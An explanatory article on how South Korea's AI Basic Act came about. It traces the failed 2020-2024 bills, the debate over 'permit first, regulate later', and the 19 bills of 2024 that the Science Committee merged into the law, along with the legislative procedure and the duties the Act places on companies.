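# How South Korea's AI Basic Act Was Made: From 19 Bills to a Law in Force

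## The Act and the steps by which a South Korean bill becomes law

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a single law that combines national planning for artificial intelligence, support for the AI industry, and legal duties for some of the companies that develop AI or use it in their products. In English its full title is roughly the Framework Act on Developing Artificial Intelligence and Creating a Foundation for Trust (Act No. 20676), though translations vary. Two analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, call it the first law in the world to join AI strategy, industry promotion and regulation in one text (김 and 오마르, 2025, *통합적 접근의 명암*). The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, made it out of 19 bills. None of the 19 became law under its own name, and the full Assembly never voted on any of them. To understand which of their clauses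 survived, and why, readers need to know when a bill's text can be changed during the procedure.

In the table below, the dates up to the final vote come from *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the press release that the Ministry of Science and ICT (the "science ministry") issued on the day the bill passed. The dates of the later amendment come from *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim.

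| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The first AI framework bill reaches the 21st Assembly |
| 29 May 2024 | The 21st Assembly's term ends and its unpassed AI bills lapse |
| 30 May 2024 | The 22nd Assembly's term begins; its members go on to introduce 19 AI bills |
| 26 November 2024 | The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science Committee) approves one merged text |
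| 17 December 2024 | The Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the Judiciary Committee) approves it |
| 26 December 2024 | The full Assembly passes it |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the Act |
| 30 December 2025 | The Assembly passes an amendment, which the government promulgates on 20 January 2026 |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act takes effect, along with part of the amendment |

(Some English sources date the passage to January 2025. The introduction to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, is one of them. January 2025 is the month of promulgation.)

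### What the Act contains

The Act has six chapters and 43 articles (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). After the general provisions, Chapter II (Articles 6 to 12) provides for a master plan for AI every three years, a National AI Committee chaired by the president, and an AI Safety Institute. Chapter III (Articles 13 to 26), the longest, covers state support for research, technical standards, training data, small firms, start-ups, skilled staff, industrial clusters and data centres. Chapter IV (Articles 27 to 36) covers ethics and trust, and the last two chapters contain the powers of investigation and the penalties. The balance of articles fits the view in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) that the Act mixes the European emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leans towards industry.

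The duties for companies sit in Articles 31 to 36. They fall on "AI business operators", the Act's term for companies that develop and provide AI or that offer products or services using it. A summary from the week of the vote, Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), sets them out:

- Operators must tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label AI-generated output (Article 31).
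- Operators of AI above a certain scale must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life cycle and report the results to the science minister (Article 32).
- Every operator must check beforehand whether its AI counts as high-impact, and may ask the minister to confirm the answer (Article 33).
- Operators of high-impact AI must have plans for managing risk, explaining the system and protecting users, must put people in charge of overseeing it, and must keep records (Article 34).
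- Companies that use high-impact AI in their products should make an effort to have its effect on basic rights assessed (Article 35).
- Foreign operators above a certain size must appoint an agent in South Korea (Article 36).

High-impact AI is AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights and that operates in one of the fields the Act lists. CSET's translation lists ten named fields, including energy supply, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, police use of biometric data, and the assessment of school pupils. An eleventh item lets the government add more by decree.

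Only some breaches of the Act lead directly to a fine. According to Shin & Kim, administrative fines of up to 30 million won apply to an operator that fails to give users the advance notice, fails to appoint the domestic agent, or disobeys the minister's order to stop or correct a breach. A company that neglects its risk-management plan under Article 34 is therefore fined only if the minister investigates and issues an order, and the company disobeys it.

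### Introduction and committee review

Either the government or members of the National Assembly can introduce a bill, and its origin affects how much scrutiny it gets before it reaches the Assembly. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute, a ministry drafts a government bill, consults the other ministries and publishes the text for comment for at least 20 days. If the draft restricts people's rights or imposes obligations on them, the Regulatory Reform Committee must examine it. The Ministry of Government Legislation then checks the drafting, the State Council (the cabinet) approves the bill, and the president signs it. The government can rewrite or abandon the bill at any of these stages before submitting it to the Assembly.

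Article 79 of the National Assembly Act requires a member to have ten signatures, including their own, to introduce a bill. Choi Jun-seon, an emeritus law professor at Sungkyunkwan University, complained in The Asia Business Daily's *The 21st National Assembly Proposes 26,000 Bills, the Highest Ever* that nobody has to assess the regulatory impact of members' bills, and that members therefore submit them indiscriminately. According to Shin & Kim's list, all 19 AI bills were members' bills. The procedure did not require their sponsors to submit the new duties for companies to the Regulatory Reform Committee.

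Ministries can still influence members' bills. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), the official manual of lawmaking procedure, notes that some of these bills are based on a draft that the government or an outside group supplied.

The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee responsible for its subject, which for AI is the Science Committee. The committee reviews a bill for an entirely new law more fully than an amendment. It announces the bill to the public, normally for at least 15 days, and must ordinarily wait 20 days before taking it up. Its expert staff write a report on the bill's merits and problems. Members hold a general debate, in which they can question the sponsor and the responsible minister, and the committee must hold a public hearing unless it votes not to.

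The bill then goes to a review subcommittee, a small group that reads it clause by clause. The committee may not waive this reading for a new law. Most of the rewriting happens here, because the subcommittee can propose amendments or draft a replacement text. It normally meets in public but may vote to meet in private. The chair can let later bills on the same subject skip the opening stages and join the others directly, after consulting the "secretaries", the members who speak for each large party group on the committee.

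Most bills that fail do so because they stall. The chair sets the agenda with the secretaries, and although the Assembly Act treats a neglected bill as placed on the agenda after a set period, no similar rule forces a vote. Bills still pending when the Assembly's four-year term ends lapse, as the AI bill did in the 21st Assembly. The Asia Business Daily counted 15,125 bills discarded in the 20th Assembly, 62.6 per cent of the total.

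The rules also let a bill's opponents delay it and its supporters speed it up. A third of a committee's members can send a disputed bill to a six-person coordination panel for up to 90 days. The largest party gets half the panel's seats, and a decision needs four votes. Three-fifths of the committee or of the whole Assembly can put a bill on a fast track, which moves it to the next stage if the committee has not finished within 180 days.

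### The committee alternative

When several bills cover one subject, the committee usually writes a new bill to replace them, called a committee alternative. The manual of the Ministry of Government Legislation distinguishes this from an ordinary committee bill, which a committee drafts on its own initiative whether or not other bills exist. An alternative requires earlier bills and keeps to their general purpose. In the manual's example, a committee has four pending bills to amend the Road Traffic Act, one from the government and three from members. The committee merges them into a single alternative, with its chair as the formal proposer, and all four originals are dropped.

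The committee votes not to send the original bills to the plenary (the full Assembly), on the premise that the alternative will pass, and records their content as reflected in the alternative. Committees use the same kind of decision to reject bills they dislike. The bill is dropped unless thirty members demand, within seven sitting days of the decision being reported to the plenary, that the full Assembly consider it. According to the manual, outright rejections are rare, and most decisions of this type set bills aside because an alternative will replace them.

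The plenary receives one text, the committee's alternative, from the committee chair. A proposal that appeared in one of the original bills but not in the alternative may never have had its own vote, so anyone tracing why it was dropped has to rely on staff reports, minutes and what the participants said elsewhere.

It also makes bills' survival rates hard to interpret. *LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025), a study of transport legislation, reports that members of the 21st Assembly proposed 23,655 bills, of which 1,359 (5.7 per cent) were approved. It counts a bill as approved if it passed the final plenary vote, but does not explain how it treats bills absorbed into alternatives. The Asia Business Daily, using the Assembly's information system, put the approval rate at 11.4 per cent of 25,806 bills on 19 April 2024. Less than three weeks later, the same newspaper's *21st National Assembly Bill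 Passage Rate at 36%, Worst Record* (2024) gave a rate of 36.6 per cent of 25,830 bills, this time counting those "processed".

These figures probably measure different things. Yun and Lee's total is about 2,000 bills lower than the newspaper's, even though it covers the whole term. Since they study members as sponsors, the most likely explanation is that they left out bills from the government and from committee chairs, including the alternatives themselves. The "processed" figure is so much higher that it presumably includes absorbed bills. If so, a bill counts as a failure in the 5.7 per cent figure even if every clause became law through an alternative, and all 19 AI bills would count as failures.

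### From the Judiciary Committee to the decree

A bill written by a committee goes to the Judiciary Committee without returning to the committee that wrote it. The Judiciary Committee checks that the text is constitutional, that it doesn't conflict with other laws or contradict itself, and that its terms are accurate. Since September 2021 the Assembly Act has expressly barred the committee from going beyond this review of "system and wording". According to The Asia Business Daily's *The 'Beopsawi 2Sowi' Entering the Grave*, one of its subcommittees, where bills used to be held with no date for their return, was nicknamed "the graveyard of bills". A bill can still stall in the Judiciary Committee, but after 60 days without good reason the original committee can decide, by consensus or by a three-fifths secret vote, to ask the Speaker to take it to the plenary.

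A bill passes the plenary if more than half of all members attend and a majority of those present vote for it. Thirty members can move an amendment if it directly concerns the bill. The Assembly can skip debate on a bill that a committee has examined, and it seldom overturns the committee's work. According to the manual, it is hardly an exaggeration to say that most bills are as good as law once the standing committee has passed them.

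After the vote, staff correct numbering, cross-references and spelling, and the Speaker transfers the bill to the government. The president then has 15 days to promulgate the bill, by publishing it in the Official Gazette, or return it with written objections. If the president does neither, the Speaker promulgates it. Because the 15 days start at the transfer, the government could promulgate the AI Basic Act 26 days after the Assembly passed it. The Assembly votes again on a returned bill by secret ballot. Daum's *How the legislature went off the rails* reports that at the last plenary session of the 21st Assembly, a vetoed bill for a special counsel investigation failed its second vote.

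The last step is the enforcement decree, a presidential decree that the responsible ministry drafts and the State Council and president approve. It may only cover matters the statute delegates to it or details needed to enforce the statute. The AI Basic Act left a lot to the decree. Shin & Kim noted in December 2024 that the decree and guidelines still had to set the exact scope of high-impact AI and the detailed standards for complying with the Act's duties. The Assembly cannot amend a decree, but Article 98-2 of the Assembly Act requires the ministry to send the draft to the standing committee. If the committee finds a conflict with the statute, the plenary can pass a resolution on it, and the government must then report what it did in response or explain why it did nothing.

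### The parties, the ministry and the outside groups

In 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol's conservative People Power Party was the ruling party but held a minority of seats in the Assembly. The Democratic Party, in opposition since Yoon took office in May 2022, held the majority. Shin & Kim attribute 5 of the 19 AI bills to the ruling side and 12 to the opposition, and list two as joint bills. The Democratic Party had enough seats to pass an AI law alone, but it would have risked a veto from Yoon, who had vetoed other bills that lacked the ruling party's support. The People Power Party could not pass a law alone. A text that both parties accepted was therefore the safe course, and the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the merger of the bills as a bipartisan agreement.

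The science ministry, under Minister Yoo Sang-im, had no vote on the bill but was involved in nearly every stage. Its officials could answer for the government in committee. The ministry drafts the three-year plan and the enforcement decree and investigates suspected breaches, so it is responsible for both promoting and regulating the AI industry.

Civil society groups, mainly digital-rights, consumer and lawyers' organisations, had far fewer ways to influence a bill. They could give a draft to a sympathetic member, comment during the public notice period, and speak at the committee's hearing if invited. These opportunities all come before the subcommittee starts merging texts. The public's next formal chance to comment is on the draft decree, when the statute is already fixed.

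## The first attempt, 2020 to 2024

AI bills had already failed before the 21st Assembly began. *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a history of Korean AI policy, lists six that lapsed with the 20th Assembly in May 2020. Only two of them, both from autumn 2019, had AI in their titles; the others dealt with robots, the "intelligent information society" or the "fourth industrial revolution". The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body that can recommend but not impose changes, gave an opinion on one of the two. It warned of discrimination and surveillance and asked the Assembly to put human rights protections into any law promoting AI, according to *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*, a news report by Park Cheol-eung published on 1 June 2020, after the bill had lapsed.

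Lee Sang-min introduced the 21st Assembly's first AI bill six weeks into its term. The review subcommittee later merged it with six bills that followed. *인공지능의 공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식(FATE)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점* (Park So-young, 2023), a brief from the Assembly's research service, lists all seven sponsors. The dates below come from Park and colleagues, except the last, which comes from a survey of AI bills that Shin & Kim published in June 2023.

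| Introduced | Sponsor | Title in English |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | Act on AI R&D, Industrial Promotion, and Ethical Responsibility |
| 3 September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Act on the Promotion of the AI Industry |
| 29 October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | Basic Act on AI Technology |
| 1 July 2021 | Jung Pil-mo | Act on the Promotion of AI and the Creation of a Trust Foundation |
| 19 July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | Act on AI |
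| 24 November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Act on Algorithms and AI |
| 7 December 2022 | Yoon Doo-hyun | Act on Fostering and Securing Trustworthiness of the AI Industry |

Yoon Doo-hyun belonged to the People Power Party. The other six were Democrats when they introduced their bills.

### From promotion to trust

A scandal broke between the third bill and the fourth. In December 2020 a company called ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and hundreds of thousands of people used it within a month. It made abusive remarks about women and minorities and disclosed personal data. ScatterLab withdrew it, and in April 2021 the privacy regulator fined the company for training it on users' private messages without proper consent. Park and colleagues regard the affair as the Korean public's first direct encounter with the harm AI could do. In May 2021,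 120 civic groups issued a joint declaration calling for an AI law with a national supervisor, risk assessment and a means of redress.

The word "trust" entered the titles of the bills that summer. The change was less abrupt than it looks from the titles, since Lee Sang-min's 2020 bill had already mentioned ethical responsibility, and the 2021 bills varied widely in how much they required of companies. Nearly three-quarters of the text of Lee Yong-bin's bill was about developing and using AI. It only required developers to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, with no sanction if they didn't.

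Yoon Young-chan's bill, four months later, imposed specific legal obligations on developers and operators. It also set up a separate regime for "high-risk AI", with a deliberative committee, extra duties for companies and rights for users. Its list had seven categories:

- AI related to human life
- biometric identification
- infrastructure such as transport, water, gas and electricity
- hiring and staff evaluation
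- essential services such as emergency response and loan ratings
- investigation, prosecution and other uses of state power that could violate basic rights
- immigration, asylum and border control

Industry followed the drafts closely. A month after Jung Pil-mo introduced his bill, BSA, a trade association for the global software industry, sent his office and the Science Committee its comments on the bill, *Act on Creating Foundation for Trust and Fostering Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

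In September 2022 the government announced that it would propose a framework act on AI itself. The next major bill came from Yoon Doo-hyun, whose party was by then in power. He kept the idea of high-risk AI, but according to Park and colleagues his bill required operators of such systems only to notify users, and left it to the government to build the infrastructure for trustworthy AI. (Shin & Kim list a second duty, to take measures that make the AI trustworthy, but they may have been describing the later merged text, since the title they give his bill is almost identical to that text's.) His bill also introduced "permit first, regulate later" into the AI legislation as a basic principle.

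### The merger of February 2023

On 14 February 2023 the review subcommittee merged the seven bills into one, titled the Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Creating a Foundation for Trust, and approved it, but the bill went no further. *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, attributes the vote to the full Science Committee, but Park So-young's brief clearly attributes it to the subcommittee.

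The fullest account of the vote comes from two digital-rights groups that opposed it, Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. Their report, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), says the subcommittee acted "suddenly". It cites the subcommittee's minutes as evidence that members hardly debated the main issues, and objects that there had been too little public discussion for an entirely new law. The Assembly did little to address that complaint afterwards, and Park and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had still not made the merged text public.

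Summaries nevertheless agree on the outline. The bill provided for a national AI plan, an AI committee and a legal basis for ethical principles, and it let companies develop AI without prior approval from the government. For AI in "high-risk areas" it added two duties. Operators had to tell users that a product or service ran on such AI, and they had to take measures to make it trustworthy and safe. Sangchul Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, gives the list of areas:

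- AI that judges or scores people in ways that significantly affect their rights and obligations
- AI that public agencies use for decisions affecting citizens
- AI that analyses biometric data for investigations or arrests
- AI in energy, drinking water, public health, medical devices, nuclear facilities and traffic

This list covers much of the same ground as Yoon Young-chan's seven categories, but in broader terms. Hiring and loan decisions would probably count as scoring, and asylum decisions as decisions by public agencies. The clearest loss is in biometric identification, which the merged text covered only in criminal investigation and arrest. Yoon's categories covered it in general, which would include a shop or an employer scanning faces.

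The bill had no penalties. Oh Byoung-il, the president of Jinbonet, went further in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of digital-rights groups. He wrote that the bill contained neither obligations nor penalties to make providers control AI's risks, and no remedies for people whom AI harmed. His claim about obligations is too strong, because Sangchul Park's summary shows that the bill included the notice and trust duties. But a company that ignored those duties would have faced no fine, so in practice Oh's description was fairly close to the truth.

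### Permit first, regulate later

Most of the criticism was directed at a clause that set out the principle of "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", as Park and colleagues translate it. In Shin & Kim's summary, companies may research AI and launch AI services by default, and the state regulates only where problems arise. A firm could thus put a recruitment system on the market without prior approval, and the authorities would step in after something went wrong.

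Park and colleagues trace the wording to Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulation, a general law on how the government makes rules. The government had already adopted the policy behind it in its AI ethics standards of December 2020, which favoured self-regulation and warned against constraints on research and industrial growth. The principle would have carried more weight in a framework act than in voluntary standards, because a framework act is meant to guide later laws and policies.

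Supporters of light rules had an economic case and a strategic one. Officials had long argued that early regulation would stifle innovation, and some considered the risks it was meant to prevent ill-defined. The strategic case was about who would own the technology. The United States and China were ahead, and Shin & Kim reported a view that laws centred on regulation could endanger South Korea's "AI sovereignty". The country has large AI developers of its own, including Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, and Kakao, which runs its main messaging app. According to Oh, an opponent of light rules, industry argues that the European Union regulates AI because it has fallen behind, and that a country with a chance of competing has no reason to hurry.

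Park So-young made a weaker version of the case in a July 2023 brief. She argued that the Assembly should introduce controls in stages because nobody can tell how far AI will develop. But she supported checks on data, internal governance and risk assessment by companies, and did not conclude that the Assembly should wait for harm. She also insisted that the government must acquire the capacity to test AI systems, investigate and enforce. The merged bill did not meet that last condition because it imposed duties without penalties.

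The bill also contained a tension between its high-risk duties, which applied before any harm had occurred, and its general principle, under which the state was to hold back until afterwards. According to Park and colleagues, industry attacked the high-risk requirements as too strict, and civil society attacked the permissive principle. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, likewise describes "proponents of innovation" who faulted the bill for copying the EU. His only citation for them is his own newspaper column of December 2023, so his account is better evidence that the argument was made than of how many people held it.

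Some members of the Assembly wanted stricter rules. Two weeks after the subcommittee's vote, a member introduced an AI liability bill with a wide range of duties for operators, rights for users, and civil penalties for breaches. Another bill of 2023 banned certain kinds of AI and set criminal penalties for developing or using them, but it also contained the permit-first principle. Park and colleagues read this as a sign of ambivalence about the two aims. It may equally show that drafters had come to include the principle as a stock phrase, without working out what it would do.

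### The ministry's reply and the Human Rights Commission

Civil society groups sent the Science Committee an opinion paper opposing the merged bill and asked it not to take the bill up. The science ministry replied on 26 April 2023, and the groups then submitted a rejoinder. Chang and colleagues record the exchange but do not set out the ministry's arguments. They say that the ministry "was effectively leading the content" of the bill. The ministry's reply to a paper addressed to a parliamentary committee supports this claim. So does Legal 500's *TMT*, an overview of Korean technology law for businesses, which has no stake in the dispute and describes the merged bill as one that the ministry supported.

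The Human Rights Commission issued its opinion that summer, but works that cite it give different dates. Park and colleagues date the decision to July 2023, Chang and colleagues say the Commission made its recommendation to the Speaker on 21 August, and Sangchul Park cites an announcement of 24 August. All three refer to the same notice on the Commission's website. The most likely explanation is that the Commission reached its decision in July, sent it to the Speaker on 21 August and published it on 24 August.

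The Commission wanted the Assembly to delete the permit-first principle and to add provisions against discrimination and human rights violations. Its other requests, in Sangchul Park's summary, would have changed the bill much more:

- stronger rights and remedies for users and for the people whose data AI systems process
- a longer list of high-risk areas
- controls on high-risk AI before release, and orders to suspend it
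- human rights impact assessments
- an independent regulator

The last of these would have taken supervision away from the ministry that was promoting the bill. Deleting the principle was a much easier request to grant, because Article 5-2 of the general regulation law would remain in force regardless of the AI bill, and the government would still prefer self-regulation.

That request was also the only one the ministry met. The ministry announced that it had revised the bill to reflect civil society's views, but according to Chang and colleagues it had only removed the permit-first clause and added nothing to companies' responsibilities. They report that the ministry told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" the opposing views. This is the opponents' account of private meetings, but it fits the bill that the ruling party introduced in the new Assembly, which also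 lacked the clause and otherwise closely resembled the 2023 text. Chang and colleagues also say that the Assembly "completely ignored" the Commission. That may be true of the Assembly's deliberations, but the Commission's best-known demand was met. It is unclear whether the ministry was responding to the Commission, the civic groups or both.

### The Seoul summit and the end of the term

By the end of 2023, other governments had acted on AI. US President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety on 30 October, and the EU's institutions agreed on their AI Act on 8 December. In November, at the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, South Korea agreed to co-host the next one.

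Civil society groups cited these events as evidence that the Korean bill was out of date, and argued that the Assembly should discard it and start again after the April 2024 election. In November 2023 they discussed their own draft law at a public forum. The ministry, however, wanted the existing bill passed. Chang and colleagues write that it used the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 as an "excuse" to press for passage. The ministry presumably wanted South Korea to have a law in place when it hosted a summit on AI safety.

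The summit fell in the last month of the Assembly's term. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* reported in November 2024 that there had been talk of a deal between the parties, but they did not reach one. The merged bill lapsed when the term ended on 29 May 2024, fifteen months after the subcommittee had approved it. It still needed approval from the full Science Committee, the Judiciary Committee and the plenary.

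### Why it failed

The first attempt formally failed because the committee never voted. It is harder to establish why it never voted, and there are three possible explanations.

Park and colleagues write that the bill came under attack from industry and civil society and "consequently" failed to progress. The bill did stop moving as soon as the objections began, and the ministry took them seriously enough to reply and later drop a clause. But the civic groups had no means of blocking a vote. The 22nd Assembly passed the December 2024 text less than seven months into its term, even though these groups opposed it on much the same grounds. If their opposition was decisive in 2023, something else must have made the committee more receptive to it then. Industry's opposition could be part of the explanation, although the permit-first principle, which the ministry withdrew, was the part of the bill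 that industry had most reason to like.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer at the consultancy VeraSafe, offers a different reason. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, a January 2025 article by Andrews for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports his view that legislators began with a permit-first approach, and that concern about generative AI and deepfakes then prevented the bill from passing. Some evidence supports this. Six of the seven bills predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the seventh followed it by about a week. Summaries of the merged text mention no duty to label AI-generated material. Members soon proposed such rules in other bills. One from May 2023 would have required labels on content made with AI, and one from June 2023 dealt with the use of AI to manipulate opinion polls in elections.

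Min's explanation is more convincing as a reason why members lost confidence in a draft written before ChatGPT than as the reason the bill stalled. The committee could have added the missing labelling rule by amendment, and it had more than a year to do so. The ministry's revision, as Chang and colleagues describe it, also does not look like a response to deepfakes. Min's explanation rests on a single sentence in an article that gives the wrong years for the 21st Assembly.

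The remaining possible explanation is party conflict over other matters. The two parties did not obviously disagree about AI, since both had supplied bills for the merger and both would back the Act in 2024. But the Science Committee also handles broadcasting, which the parties regularly fight over, and its chair agrees on the agenda with the parties' secretaries. A quarrel about one subject can therefore hold up a bill on another that has little opposition. The Assembly's general record makes this plausible, because most of its bills were still pending in early May 2024 and the AI bill was not unusual in stalling. However, direct evidence is lacking. Park and colleagues, Andrews, and Chang and colleagues all discuss the bill's failure without mentioning such a quarrel.

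The explanations may apply to different periods. Criticism from both sides and the arrival of generative AI would explain why the committee was reluctant to take up the bill in 2023. They are a weaker explanation for May 2024, when the ministry had dropped the most disputed clause and was pushing for a vote. By then the committee needed time and some cooperation between the parties, and both were scarce in the last weeks of the term, after the election. Before the election, Oh had written that the outgoing Assembly was unlikely to discuss the AI bills fully and that civil society would take its own draft to the next one.

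The next Assembly still started from the old text. The ruling party's bill, sponsored by Jung Jeom-sik, kept most of it, and two other 2024 bills brought back the permit-first clause. Chambers' *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, a law-firm article on the new bills, found that their basic structure differed little from that of the 21st Assembly's bills.

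## The 19 bills of 2024 and how they differed

Between 30 May and 26 November 2024, members introduced all 19 bills that were later merged into the AI Basic Act, though the lawmaking behind the Act took more than four years. Shin & Kim, Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and law professor Kyoungjin Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* all place the 19 in the 22nd Assembly. Chambers counts nine AI bills in the previous Assembly, but those had lapsed, so the Science Committee could not include them in the merger.

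Ahn Cheol-soo's bill was only the 53rd of any kind submitted to the new Assembly. The Assembly had four AI bills by about 19 June and 11 by 28 October, and the other eight came in the four weeks before the merger. Shin & Kim (2024) listed three new AI bills in a bulletin on the week of 11 to 17 November.

The three bills of mid-November were introduced too late for the public hearing on AI law. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) describes the hearing as the new Assembly's first significant discussion of AI laws, and reports that the experts debated whether to put promotion or regulation first. Bae Kyung-hoon, the director of LG's AI research institute, argued for a minimal set of standards. The hearing took place on a Tuesday, which makes it 24 September, although Chambers gives the 25th. The three bills, one of them from the committee's chair,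 Choi Min-hee, reached the Assembly about seven weeks later and at most 15 days before the committee approved its merged text. The usual wait is 20 days, so the committee must have waived it or let these bills join the others directly.

A member could benefit from introducing a bill late, because the Assembly records the content of a merged bill as reflected in the alternative. Cho In-cheol's bill, introduced in June, shows how a sponsor could use this. The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reported in December that his bill had passed the plenary and had laid the foundation for the alternative, although the plenary had voted only on the alternative.

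The table below lists the bills by number. The first two digits stand for the 22nd Assembly and the rest follow the order of submission, which helps narrow down when each bill was submitted. The titles and numbers of the first 11 come from *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, an opinion paper of 31 October 2024 in which four civil society groups compared the bills clause by clause. The groups were Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital committee of Minbyun, a lawyers' association. They were campaigning against most of these bills, but their comparison gives article numbers and largely matches Chambers where the two overlap. For the last five bills, Shin & Kim's list gives only the sponsors.

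| Lead sponsor | Side | Number | Introduced (2024) | Title in English | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Ruling | 2200053 | By 19 June | Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | Promotion, with a longer high-risk list |
| Jung Jeom-sik | Ruling | 2200543 | By 19 June | Act on the Development of AI and the Creation of a Foundation for Trust | Promotion, with duties for high-risk and very large AI |
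| Cho In-cheol | Opposition | 2200673 | 19 June (announced) | Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | Promotion, especially through regional AI clusters |
| Kim Seong-won | Ruling | 2200675 | About 19 June | Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Securing Trust | Promotion under "permit first, regulate later" |
| Min Hyung-bae | Opposition | 2201158 | June to October | Basic Act on AI Technology | General framework |
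| Kwon Chil-seung | Opposition | 2201399 | June to October | Act on the Development and Use of AI | Regulation, including banned AI |
| Han Min-soo | Opposition | 2203072 | June to October | Basic Act on AI | General framework |
| Hwang Hee | Opposition | 2203235 | June to October | AI Liability Act | Duties for companies and rights for users |
| Bae Jun-young | Ruling | 2203297 | June to October | Act on Promoting the Development of AI and on Social Responsibility | Promotion and responsibility |
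| Lee Hoon-ki | Opposition | 2203960 | June to October | Act on the Development of AI and Securing Safety | Development, with impact assessment |
| Kim Woo-young | Opposition | 2204250 | June to October | Special Act on Promoting the AI Industry and Securing Trust | Promotion, with duties for general-purpose models |
| Lee Hai-min | Opposition | – | 11–17 November | Act on Promoting the AI Industry and the Use of AI | Promotion and competitiveness |
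| Chung Dong-young | Opposition | – | 11–17 November | Act on Promoting the AI Industry | Promotion and competitiveness |
| Choi Min-hee | Opposition | – | 11–17 November | Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Creating a Foundation for Trust | Promotion and competitiveness |
| Jeong Hee-yong | Ruling | – | By 26 November | – | – |
| Lee Jeong-heon | Opposition | – | By 26 November | – | – |
| Hwang Jung-a | Opposition | – | By 26 November | – | – |
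| Cho Seoung-lae | Joint | – | By 26 November | – | – |
| Lee In-seon | Joint | – | By 26 November | – | – |

Some of the titles had been used before. Min Hyung-bae had used his for a bill in October 2020, and Choi Min-hee's was also the title of the merged bill that lapsed in May 2024. The final Act has the same title as Jung Jeom-sik's bill, with the word "Framework" added.

### The Jung Jeom-sik bill

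Jung's bill was the ruling party's main text and the one its opponents took most seriously. When civil society groups published their first opinion on the new Assembly's AI legislation, on 1 July, they wrote it mainly about his bill. It defined "high-risk-area AI" by listing the fields in which companies and public bodies use it:

- the supply of energy and drinking water
- the provision and use of health care
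- medical devices
- the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, loan checks and other judgments that seriously affect a person's rights and obligations
- the main operation of vehicles, transport facilities and traffic systems
- public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a public service or what they must pay
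- anything else with a serious effect on safety, health or basic rights that the government adds by decree

The eight named fields are those of the February 2023 text in a different order, with the same narrow treatment of biometric data.

Article 28 required companies whose AI was on the list to run a risk-management plan, keep documents showing the steps they had taken, have people supervise the system, and run a plan for protecting users. They also had to be able to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind those results and the data used in training, as far as technically possible. A national committee could add other measures.

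The four groups thought this article would achieve almost nothing because it had no penalty and did not make clear whether the company that built a system or the company that used it in a service had to comply. They also objected to the words "technically possible", and asked who would answer for an important decision made with AI that nobody could explain. This is a strong objection, because the clause would have required the least of companies whose systems were hardest to understand. Lawyers at Lee & Ko, in their Chambers article, saw the same lack of detail in the bills more favourably, because it avoided prescriptive rules that could impede innovation and left companies some discretion, with guidelines to follow later.

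Jung's bill also contained provisions that do not appear in summaries of the 2023 text. It required companies to label the output of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Providers of generative AI trained with more computing power than a threshold set by decree also had to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Training compute is a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be, so this duty could apply to a powerful model that nobody had yet used in a high-risk field. The bill also gave a legal basis to an AI safety institute. Chambers connects that proposal with the international AI summits of 2023 and 2024, after which several governments set up such institutes, and notes that the science ministry planned to open its own by November 2024.

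### Seven relatives and a thinner version

Seven other bills, by Ahn, Cho In-cheol, Min, Han, Bae, Lee Hoon-ki and Kim Woo-young, had broadly the same high-risk list and the same kind of trust duties as Jung's. They cannot all have copied Jung's bill, because Ahn submitted his before Jung did. The similarity more likely comes from the 2023 text, which all the sponsors could draw on.

Most of these members added provisions of their own. Ahn's list covered the processing of biometric data in general, and named credit ratings and digital medical devices. Of the 11 bills, only his, Kwon's and Hwang Hee's included principles of non-discrimination and transparency. Lee Hoon-ki's bill asked companies to make an effort to assess the effects of their AI, an idea that reappears in Article 35 of the Act. Cho's bill required an emergency stop function in AI products.

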